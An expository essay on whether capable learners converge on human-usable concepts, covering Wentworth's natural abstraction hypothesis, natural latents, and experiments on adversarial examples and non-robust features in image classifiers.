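# Non-robust features and superhuman game concepts as evidence against human-compatible abstractions

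## What is the claim that capable learners converge on human-usable concepts, and what could count against it?

Neural networks get their concepts from training. An engineer chooses an architecture, training data and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until it scores well. Nobody programs the idea of a dog into an image classifier, or of a safe king into a chess network. Researchers disagree on the empirical questions of whether something like these ideas forms in the network anyway, and whether ideas form there that no person has.

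The convergence claim is that a wide range of capable learners arrive at the same abstractions, and that people can use them. Its best-known form is the natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) by John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (trying to make AI systems pursue what people want). Two bodies of evidence seem to count against the claim. Image classifiers rely on predictive patterns that mean nothing to people, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, appears to use ideas that no human player had. The claim's defenders have meant several things by it, and how much either body of evidence weakens it depends on which version is meant.

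### Basic terms

A feature is a function of the input that a network computes and can use for its task. In a classifier of photographs, one feature might be a number that rises when the picture contains a patch of fur. Features need not correspond to individual neurons. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence* (2021), a survey of the debate, describes a neuron that responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and spiders' legs. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with each other as a result.

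An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps what matters for predicting other things and drops the rest. A gear is made of a huge number of atoms, but predicting what the gearbox will do next takes only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. If a network tracks this angle, the feature it computes is also an abstraction. But a feature that happens to separate two folders of photographs may summarise nothing useful outside them.

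An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), an essay on a rival to Wentworth's view, describes a picture that people see as an apple under barely visible noise but that the network confidently labels "toaster". A robust feature stays predictive under every allowed small change to the input. A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary data, but a small change chosen to defeat it can make it stop predicting the label or predict the wrong one. An example would be a faint pixel pattern that usually accompanies toasters and that an attacker can add to a picture of an apple. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for the small change that most misleads the network and trains the network on the altered apple with the label "apple", so that small changes no longer alter its answer.

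Self-play means learning a game only by playing against oneself, without human games. The program starts from the rules and more or less random moves, plays a game, and shifts towards the moves that led to wins. This matters for the convergence claim because most networks get human concepts along with their data, while a self-taught chess program has no human games to get them from. A commenter in the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that training a network to predict English captions for photographs strongly encourages it to acquire English-language concepts. If the network then shares concepts with people, the captions may be the whole reason.

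To find out whether a network represents a concept, researchers often fit a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression on the network's internal activations (the numbers its units take on for a given input). For chess, they might record the activations for ten thousand positions, label the positions in which a king is in check, find a weighted sum of activations that distinguishes check from no check, and test it on new positions. If it works, the weights define a direction in the space of activations, called a concept vector. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) notes that many methods for detecting concepts in models and steering them presuppose such directions, but that the linear representations they depend on can appear and disappear during training and seldom become perfect. A successful probe also shows only that the activations contain information about check, which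 the network may not use.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth starts from the idea that most details of a physical system have no traceable effect at a distance. His standard example, repeated in *The Plan* (2025), is a gas in a box. Each collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so an observer who begins with even a tiny error soon knows nothing about individual molecules. Anything the observer can still predict about the gas's motion follows from the conserved quantities: the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. This holds whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because the loss of information happens in the gas.

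The hypothesis extends this to the world at large, and Wentworth divides it into three parts:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that is relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

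Each part could be false while the others hold. For instance, machines might agree with one another on summaries that people do not use. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports something like this in its comparison of how language models and people characterise abstract concepts. Models from different providers correlated substantially more with one another than with people, and the larger models were not reliably closer to people. But the paper compares behaviour, while Wentworth's claim concerns the structures that systems use internally, and two systems can give identical answers using quite different internal structures.

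Wentworth proposed a separate test for each part. The test for abstractability is to run a detailed low-level simulation of something realistic and check whether the information that reaches distant places is low-dimensional. The test for human-compatibility is to check whether the same procedure yields objects that people recognise. The test for convergence is to train networks in a simulated world whose abstractions are already known and look for those abstractions inside the networks. According to a participant in the same discussion, an early follow-up took a randomly wired network of variables and compared two distant regions of 110 variables each. Between three and ten dimensions, depending on how one counts, captured the relationship between the regions. This supports abstractability but gives little evidence on human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of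 a randomly wired network.

Wentworth accepts that a mind may lack some natural abstractions. A tribe on an equatorial island may never form the concept of snow, and an alien who cares about nothing on the Earth's surface will probably have no concept of trees. But he denies that there is a continuum of concepts slightly different from "tree", any of which a mind might settle on. He argues that people could not learn each other's words from a handful of examples, as they do, unless the candidate meanings were few and clearly distinct. A critic in the discussion objected that concepts should shift smoothly with a learner's values, algorithms and senses. Wentworth replied with an analogy to clustering. Different algorithms will place the centre of a cluster slightly differently, but they will give one of a few distinct answers, such as six, three or two, for the number of clusters.

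Wentworth's interest in the claim is practical. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the microphysical states underneath, so to give a machine a human goal, someone has to find those objects among the machine's concepts. In *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's programme, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) argue that if people and AI systems share abstractions, attempts to interpret a network's internals are much more likely to succeed, and directing the system may come down to pointing it at a concept it already has. Otherwise, researchers may first have to make the system use human concepts.

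### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a precise form to the part of the hypothesis that can be proved. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. Suppose a system has two observable parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that the parts are independent given Λ, so once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.

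P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The other is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

Real cases meet the redundancy condition only approximately. The paper then requires H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each part, where H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after one has seen Xᵢ, and ε is a small number. (With more than two parts, Wentworth and Lorell ask that every single part suffice, which is a good deal more than surviving the loss of any one.)

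A natural latent contains everything that the parts have in common and nothing else. For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, then another thousand. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias mediates between them. Either batch also determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the bias is approximately redundant, and hence approximately a natural latent. If we add the result of the first flip to the bias, the pair still mediates, but nobody can recover that flip from the second batch, so redundancy fails. If we instead keep only which side came up more often, either batch will nearly always reveal it; Wentworth and Lorell calculate an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. But mediation fails, because nine hundred heads in the first batch still make a lopsided second batch more likely than a bare majority would.

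The theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who reason by the rules of probability. They make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that mediates between the two, but their models may otherwise have nothing in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. A natural latent can be read off either X₁ or X₂ alone, which makes it part of the information they share. Bob's variable must contain all of that shared information because it mediates between them, so it must contain Alice's variable. For the converse, suppose Alice's variable is a function of any mediator Bob could use. X₁ and X₂ are each mediators, so her variable must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. If both learners have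 natural latents, each variable determines the other, and the two carry the same information.

In the toy case from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob models them with a large neural network. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the die's bias is a function of Bob's internal variables, however strange his network looks from inside. The theorem establishes only that the information is present, and the function might be so convoluted that no linear probe would find it.

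The theorem also does not show that learners will in fact form natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect them to because a natural latent is the smallest variable that does the mediating, and so suits any predictor with limited bandwidth, but they present this as intuition, not as a theorem. Natural latents do not always exist. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* objected that no single atom of a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog, and the reply conceded that strict redundancy is the wrong condition for most day-to-day abstractions and that the right one is still under investigation. Perhaps most important here, the theorem assumes that the learners make the same predictions. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, a respondent who is evidently one of the authors acknowledged that the result is not known to hold when learners agree only approximately, although there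 are partial workarounds. The theorem therefore does not cover people paired with a classifier that labels an apple a toaster, or grandmasters paired with a chess program that forecasts results better than any of them, because the members of each pair disagree about those cases.

### Four strengths of the claim

"Capable learners converge" can mean something very bold or something rather modest. John Maxwell, whose proposal *Implications and Evidence* takes up, separated a "unique" abstraction hypothesis, on which there is one set of abstractions for people and machines alike, from a "useful" one, on which the good abstractions are few enough that a machine which casts its net widely will catch ours among others. Chan and colleagues cut more finely, and distinguish among other things between learning the same abstractions and being able to learn them. For weighing evidence, four versions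 are worth keeping apart:

1. Total overlap: capable learners share all their concepts.
2. Core overlap: they share the main ones.
3. Learnability: people can learn whatever concepts the machine uses.
4. Presence: the human concepts are somewhere in the machine, perhaps beside others.

Total overlap is false if even one capable learner uses a concept that another lacks. Examples are easy to find. Some ancient cultures had no number zero, and Chan and colleagues cite experiments in which networks with the same architecture, given the same data in the same order, learned different representations for the same mathematical task. Wentworth does not defend total overlap, so a finding that refutes only this version counts little against his view.

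Core overlap is harder to test because someone has to decide which concepts are central. A workable criterion is that a concept is central to a learner if its performance across a broad range of tasks would drop sharply without that concept. A broadly capable system would then refute the claim if it lost little ability when researchers removed the human concepts from its computations, or most of its ability when they removed the non-human ones. One odd, marginal feature would not refute the claim. Nor would a low similarity score between two networks' activations, and a high score would not confirm it. A team at MIT had used such scores to suggest that networks grow more alike as they grow more capable, but EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) reports that when Maria Brbic's laboratory revisited the idea, it repeatedly faced the question of what the scores meant.

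Researchers trying to refute learnability would have to show that a machine relies on some concept, teach it to able and willing people by a method that works for comparable concepts, and find that they still cannot use it. Without that comparison, the teaching may be what failed. One commenter on *Implications and Evidence* remarks that a person from two hundred years ago would struggle with quantum mechanics, but this would not show that they were incapable of learning it. Wentworth appears to accept learnability. In the same discussion, he expects unfamiliar machine concepts to be "the kinds-of-concepts which a human is capable of using", but only until machines have enough hardware to handle abstractions that do not fit into a human brain.

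The presence claim would be false if a machine performed a task well and had many examples of some human concept in its training data, yet contained nothing from which the concept could be recovered. A failed linear probe is weak evidence of this, since the network may encode the concept nonlinearly. But if the probe can be arbitrarily complex, the claim becomes trivial, because a network that preserves its input preserves every function of that input, and such a probe could recover almost any concept. The claim has content only if it requires that the concept be recoverable by simple means or that the network use it.

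Total overlap implies the other three versions of the claim, but the four can't be ranked by strength because learnability and presence are independent. A machine could have every human concept and also some that no person will ever grasp, or it could use only concepts that people could learn easily and still lack most of the ones we already have.

All four also leave open which learners the claim covers. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares learners to sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar bodies because both had a backbone and needed to swim fast. Squid, which have no backbone, evolved a different form. On this account, learners form the same concepts when they face similar data and pressures, and may form different ones when these change. A critic of the essay replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory doing so, are nearly universal,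 and that a claim requiring more shared pressures than these is no longer strong enough to be interesting.

### Three senses of "alien"

People who call a machine's concept alien may mean that humans cannot perceive what it responds to. The noise that makes an image classifier label an apple as a toaster is alien in this sense, and so is much of what an animal learns from sonar or smell. But people can understand things they cannot perceive, as physicists understand ultraviolet light.

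Or they may mean that people have no word for it, because nobody has yet formed or needed the concept. Zero was once alien in this way. A machine-unique concept, one that a machine uses and people do not yet have, is alien in at least this sense, whether or not people could learn it. Learning such a concept sometimes takes more than coining a term. In an example from the discussion of Wentworth's post, traditional Polynesian navigators steer between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was a refuge for emergencies, although it sometimes does not exist. The navigators, in turn, had extreme difficulty understanding what a bird's-eye map represents.

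The remaining sense is that people cannot learn the concept at all. The most likely cases are summaries too large for a brain. Wentworth's example is the range of DNA sequences typical of trees, which is compact compared with all the trees in the world but still far more than anyone can hold in mind. He points out that people can still refer to it, reason about it and estimate parts of it. A commenter on *The Plan* offers a harder case. A simulation of methanol molecules reproduces the freezing point of −98 °C, and people can understand the simulation's code, but the commenter holds that no one can follow the many interactions that make it −98 °C rather than −96 °C.

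The three senses of "alien" bear on different versions of the convergence claim. A concept that is merely unnamed refutes total overlap but not learnability. The same is true of an imperceptible concept, but if the machine's performance depends mainly on such concepts, they also count against core overlap. Only an unlearnable concept refutes learnability. No alien concept in any of these senses refutes presence, because a machine can have it and the human concepts as well.

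## Do image classifiers rely on predictive patterns that people cannot see?

An ordinary image classifier can label 95% of new photographs correctly, yet mislabel nearly all of them after someone alters each one too slightly for people to notice. Early explanations mostly treated these errors on altered images, known as adversarial examples, as a malfunction caused by overfitting to a limited training set, the nearly linear way networks respond to small changes, or the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where almost every point may lie close to a boundary between classes. If these explanations are complete, adversarial examples have little bearing on the convergence claim, because the alterations don't correspond to anything the network has learned about the objects it classifies.

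Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial alterations change patterns that predict the label in ordinary photographs but that people do not see. Training rewards a network for accuracy alone, so ears and a tail have no advantage over any other pattern that predicts "cat" equally well. Replying to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) described the rival views as two worlds. In World 1, an adversarial example exploits an oversensitivity that does not help classify natural images, while in World 2 it flips a feature that does. Researchers can tell the two apart by testing what a second network can learn from the alterations alone.

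### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. They rescale every feature f so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data, and call it useful if its value f(x) for an image x agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an attacker has picked, separately for each image, the allowed change δ that does the most harm:

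E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful non-robust feature has a usefulness ρ clearly above zero, but its average under attack is negative.

People decide which changes to an image are allowed. Researchers usually allow any change below a fixed size, on the grounds that people do not notice changes that small. The same pattern could therefore be robust under one limit and non-robust under another, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon.

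A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. Ordinary training puts weight on any feature that agrees with the label, whether or not it is robust. In adversarial training, a feature that reverses under attack causes errors and tends to lose its weight.

### One strong cue and a thousand weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example of how a feature can be both highly accurate and easy to reverse. Each input consists of one strong cue and a thousand weak ones. The strong cue is +1 or −1 and equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak cue is a normally distributed number with variance 1 and a mean of 0.1 times the label, so its sign matches the label only about 54% of the time.

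The average of the weak cues does far better. Its mean is still 0.1 times the label, but averaging a thousand independent numbers shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√1000, or about 0.032. The mean now lies 3.16 standard deviations from zero, so

P(the average has the right sign) = Φ(0.1 × √1000) = Φ(3.16) ≈ 0.999

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier that goes by the average is right about 99.9% of the time, and one that goes by the strong cue is right 95% of the time. Training for accuracy alone will favour the average.

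Now suppose an attacker can move every cue by up to 0.2, which is small compared with the noise in any one weak cue. If the attacker shifts all thousand weak cues by 0.2 against the label, their mean goes from 0.1 to −0.1 times the label, which is exactly the distribution they would have if the label were the opposite one. Their average is now wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong cue only shrinks from 1 to 0.8, or from −1 to −0.8, so its sign is still right 95% of the time. Under the definitions, the strong cue has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls to 0.70 under attack. The average, rescaled to variance one, has a usefulness of 0.95, which falls to −0.95.

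Combining the cues more cleverly does not help. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an error rate of e on ordinary inputs classifies at most 19e of attacked inputs correctly. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs. The strong cue is wrong in 5% of them, but the classifier errs on only 1%, so it must follow the weak cues in at least four-fifths of the cases where the strong cue is wrong. The attack creates the same kind of conflict in the 95% of inputs where the strong cue is right, but there the weak cues are wrong. The classifier still follows the weak cues in at least four-fifths of these cases, so it classifies at most 19% of attacked inputs correctly.

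Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for something similar in real photographs of trucks and frogs. Goh broke the images down into linear patterns, from coarse to fine, and measured how useful and how robust each one was. The fine patterns were non-robust, but they barely predicted the label, and no single pattern was both clearly useful and non-robust. Goh then combined the non-robust patterns, much as the average combines the weak cues in the toy example, and got a feature that was both clearly useful and non-robust.

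Even without pooling, a cue can be very reliable and still non-robust if it is small compared with the changes an attacker may make. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes that form bell-shaped clouds of points around μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ. If the measurements are independent, the most accurate rule weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one measurement has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, while another has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The larger measurement has the right sign 84% of the time. The smaller one is almost never wrong, because its mean is five standard deviations from zero, and it gets a weight of 250 against 1 for the larger. But a shift of 0.2 is enough to make one class's values on the smaller measurement look like the other's.

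For a slightly simplified version of this problem, they prove that adversarial training with small allowed changes leaves μ as it was but replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the allowed change grows. When λ is very large, Σᵣ is simply Σ. If 1/λ is 0.01, the variance of the larger measurement barely moves, from 1 to 1.02, but that of the smaller one rises from 0.0004 to about 0.012, and its weight drops from 250 to about 8. The adversarially trained classifier treats the small cue as much noisier than it is.

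### A training set meant to hold only robust features

Nobody has a list of the cues in real photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to edit the training data. They worked with two datasets. The first was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. The second was a restricted version of ImageNet, a much larger collection, in which they grouped some of the categories into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

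They first tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. The features that the robust network uses should then match the label, while the other features come from the random image and should have no systematic relation to the label. As a control, they built a second set in the same way with an ordinary network. They then used ordinary training to train new networks on each set and tested them on the normal CIFAR-10 test images.

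| Training data and method | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Images edited with the robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Images edited with the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

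The attack sizes are Euclidean distances between images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, so an attack of size 0.5 spread evenly across them would change each by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 brightness steps.

Ordinary training on the original images produces a network that fails almost completely under attack. The same training on the images edited with the robust network produced one that was right nearly half the time under the smaller attack. A network's vulnerability therefore depends partly on its training data. Engstrom and colleagues point out that this counts against any explanation that blames a particular architecture or training algorithm alone.

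But the editing did not remove all the non-robust features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with attacks that can change each pixel value by up to a fixed limit. With a limit of 8/255, the network trained on the "robust" images classified 2.0% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They traced most of the successful attacks at this strength to non-robust features that the network had learned from the edited images. The experiment shows that changing the data can make a network more robust, but it does not cleanly separate robust from non-robust features.

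### Photographs that look mislabelled

The paper's main experiment leaves the visible content of the photographs alone and changes the patterns that people do not see. It has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original photographs.
2. Take a training photograph, say of a cat, and choose a target class, say deer.
3. Alter the pixels, within a limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, to make the classifier answer "deer".
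4. Put the altered picture, which still looks like a cat, into a new training set with the label "deer".
5. Do this for every training photograph, train a new classifier from scratch on the result, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues made two versions. In the random-label set, they drew the target class at random for each picture. In the shifted-label set, they gave every class the label of the next class on the list, so all the cats were labeled "deer" and all the deer were labeled "dog". To a person, both sets are full of wrong labels.

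In World 1, the new classifier should be useless, because it would learn to associate "deer" with some quirk of the original classifier that doesn't help identify deer in ordinary photographs. In fact, the new classifiers did far better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

| Training set | Relation of visible cues to the given label | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
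|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random labels | None, or very slight | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted labels | Consistently misleading | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The test photographs were unaltered, so a classifier could succeed on them only by using patterns found in ordinary pictures of deer. The alterations to the training images must therefore have added some of those patterns to the training set. This result is hard to explain in World 1.

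The classes in restricted ImageNet are very uneven. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original categories, so a classifier that always answered "dog" might score close to 58%. But a classifier wouldn't learn to do that from either altered set, because the random labels are spread evenly over the nine classes and the most common label in the shifted-label set is not "dog".

The 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is stronger evidence than the 63.3%, although it is lower. A network could have predicted the shifted training labels very well by recognising cats and calling them deer, but it would then have got almost every normal test photograph wrong. When Ilyas and colleagues scored the new classifier against shifted test labels, it matched only 16.2% of them. Its answers therefore followed the hidden patterns much more often than the visible ones, even though both had predicted the labels throughout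 training.

They then rebuilt the shifted-label set using an adversarially trained network in the first step. Small changes seldom flip such a network's answers, so the alterations should add few non-robust features of the new label. The result reversed, with a classifier trained on this set matching 5.8% of the correct test labels and 65.5% of the shifted ones. It had mostly learned the shifted labels, for example calling cats deer. The original result therefore depends on which features the first network uses, not just on adding small perturbations to the pictures.

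The shifted labels also address a weakness in the definitions. Goh showed that a robust, useful feature mixed with a fragile, useless one can qualify as a useful non-robust feature, even though its fragile part predicts nothing. If all non-robust features were such mixtures, an attacker could flip only the useless part. The useful part would then be paired with the wrong label in the shifted-label set, and a classifier trained on that set would fail on normal photographs. The 43.7% accuracy shows that not all non-robust features are such mixtures, though Goh notes that nobody had yet found a definition that excludes them.

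### Other networks and other images

Attackers have long known that an image altered to fool one network often fools others, including networks with a different architecture and different training images. This is easier to explain if the alterations change patterns in the data that many networks learn than if they exploit the peculiarities of one network.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on a shifted-label set made with one of them, a ResNet-50. The architectures that then did better on normal test photographs were also the ones whose ordinarily trained versions were more easily fooled by attacks designed for the ResNet-50. Five architectures are a small sample, but the pattern also held when the researchers counted only attacks that produced the attacker's intended wrong answer. This suggests that networks converge to some degree on the same non-robust features.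 In terms of Wentworth's three-part hypothesis, this would be convergence among machines without human-compatibility.

The basic result has replicated well. The online journal Distill invited other researchers to examine the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, each reproduced the mislabelled-data results with their own code. None of the commenters' attempts at replication failed. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) adds some theoretical support. It proves that, for very wide two-layer networks, the perturbations contain enough information about the classes for a new network to generalise from them, whatever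 the distribution of the data.

The effect also appears in medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label experiment on five medical data sets. Networks trained only on the altered, apparently mislabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on a pneumonia data set, where guessing would give 50%.

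Mouton and colleagues also tested their networks on images degraded in ordinary ways, such as by blur, noise or a change of contrast. On the tissue slides, the accuracy of a normally trained network fell from 88.55% to 24.89%. An adversarially trained network started lower, at 76.08%, but fell only to 45.78%. They attribute the difference to non-robust features. If they are right, these features break down under accidental changes as well as deliberate ones. All the degradations were artificial and the images were only 32 pixels across, so we don't yet know whether hospital images from a different scanner would have the same effect.

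### Could visible cues have leaked into the alterations?

Another possible explanation for the result of the random-label experiment is that the alterations contain traces of ordinary, visible cues, too weak for a person to notice but strong enough for a network to learn from.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the possibility with a single robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can change by 0.1. In their example, half the cats and half the dogs are randomly labelled "cat" and the rest "dog", and the attacker shifts the feature in each picture by 0.1 towards the new label. The feature is now 1.1 for cats labelled "cat" and −0.9 for dogs labelled "cat", so the average for that label is 0.1. The average for the label "dog" is likewise −0.1. The feature keeps its original sign for every animal, but it now has a small correlation with the labels, in the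 right direction. A network could learn this correlation and then classify normal photographs correctly without using any non-robust feature.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much robust cues leak into the altered images. Goh trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and took its ten provably robust features, one for each class. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the altered images using only these features. If no robust cues had leaked into the alterations, a classifier trained on the random-label set should have done no better than chance on normal test images. It scored 23.5%, so some leakage does occur.

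Goh describes this leakage as at least 23.5 points out of 88. But 88% matches the accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues report for restricted ImageNet, whereas Goh's features come from CIFAR-10, where they report 63.3%. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so leakage accounts for at least 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. The true share could be larger, because robust features that are not linear may have leaked too. The random-label set that Ilyas and colleagues built with an adversarially trained network also suggests leakage. It should have contained few useful non-robust features, but a classifier trained on it still scored 25.2%. Mouton and colleagues also chose their target classes at random, so some of the accuracy they credit to non-robust features may come from leakage.

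On the shifted-label set, Goh's classifier scored 6.81%, which is below chance. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed this set partly to exclude leakage, and their cat-and-dog example shows why it does. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and every cat is relabelled "dog" and every dog "cat". The attacker can move the feature to 0.9 for the cats and −0.9 for the dogs, but any leakage is far too weak to reverse the feature's association with the wrong label. A network that learns from the feature will therefore misclassify normal photographs. Goh accepts that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the 43.7%.

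The leakage test therefore weakens the random-label result but not the shifted-label result. Ordinary photographs contain patterns that people do not see but that predict the class well enough for a network to learn from them, even when everything visible indicates a different class. Engstrom and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example uses such patterns, and Nakkiran showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) that some do not.

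A classifier can learn from these patterns alone, but it does not necessarily need them. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made a network far less dependent on non-robust features, and its accuracy on normal images fell only from 95.25% to 90.83%. Either the hidden patterns or the visible ones are therefore enough to predict most labels. The classifier's use of hidden patterns refutes total overlap, but it is much weaker evidence against core overlap, since the classifier keeps most of its accuracy when it relies far less on them. Ilyas and colleagues also draw the stronger conclusion that explanations of networks that use these patterns cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people, but this depends on whether such a pattern counts as a concept.

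## Do those patterns belong to the data or to the network?

Any learner could find a pattern that predicts "deer" in ordinary photographs. If networks use the pattern and people miss it, networks and people have learned different things from the same world, which should seldom happen if the convergence claim is right. A quirk of one trained network is much weaker evidence against that claim, because it carries no information about deer and may vanish when someone retrains the network from a different random start.

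The shifted-label experiment showed that some adversarial alterations contain patterns from the data. It did not determine how many do, or whether a learner with a different task would pick up the same patterns.

### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran tried to build alterations that exploit nothing except the quirks of a single network. The usual attack changes the pixels in whatever direction most raises the network's score for the target class, and that direction may carry real information. Planes usually appear against blue sky, so an attack that pushes a photograph of a dog towards "plane" may make it slightly bluer. To exclude this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, and chose the alteration that minimises

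L(f, x, target label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true label)

where L is the loss (the penalty for a wrong answer), f is the attacked network and f₁ to f₁₀ are the others. The first term is small when f gives the answer the attacker wants, and the second is small when the other ten still give the correct one. Extra blue would push all eleven networks towards "plane", so the second term penalises it.

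Nakkiran then tried each attack on a freshly trained network and repeated the shifted-label experiment with the new alterations. The Euclidean attacks had a limit of 2.5, five times the limit Ilyas and colleagues used, and the per-pixel attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Trained on the shifted-label set: correct on normal photographs | Trained on the shifted-label set: matches shifted labels |
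|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Euclidean | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary, per-pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, per-pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's alterations fool the network they target about as reliably as ordinary ones, but they almost never fool another network, and a network trained on them learns to label cats as deer. They contain almost nothing that helps classify normal photographs. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result and pointed out that removing transfer between networks also removed what a new network could learn from the alterations, which strengthens the link between transfer and learnable information.

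A network trained on the output of the ordinary per-pixel attack followed the visible cues 40.4% of the time and the hidden ones 23.7%, whereas in the original experiment the network followed the hidden cues much more often. How strongly a network prefers the hidden cues evidently depends on the kind of attack that added them.

Nakkiran's pictures also showed that a network can be trained on labels the first network agrees with and still fail on normal photographs. This helped to settle a dispute over Eric Wallace's suggestion, in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), that the second network might simply be reproducing the first. Every altered picture carries the label that the first network gives it, and enough such pictures might determine the first network's whole behaviour, much as two points determine a straight line. In about 99% of cases, Nakkiran's pictures also carry the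 labels that the first network gives them, but the networks trained on them got under 3% of normal photographs right.

Networks can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran generated images entirely black or white, apart from a little pixel noise, and gave a tenth of them the wrong label. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a classifier that goes by brightness can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network's output has to change very steeply to fit a wrongly labelled white image among thousands of correctly labelled ones, and an attacker can exploit that steepness. After one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels,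 the network was still robust.

Nakkiran raises a problem with the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, such as brightness, we can define a second function that equals it on every image the data can contain but reverses on very slightly different images. The second function is useful and non-robust by the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, and we can construct one for any dataset. We therefore can't determine from the definition alone whether a fragile pattern belongs to the data, and have to look at what learners pick up in practice.

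### Scoring an alteration with retrained networks

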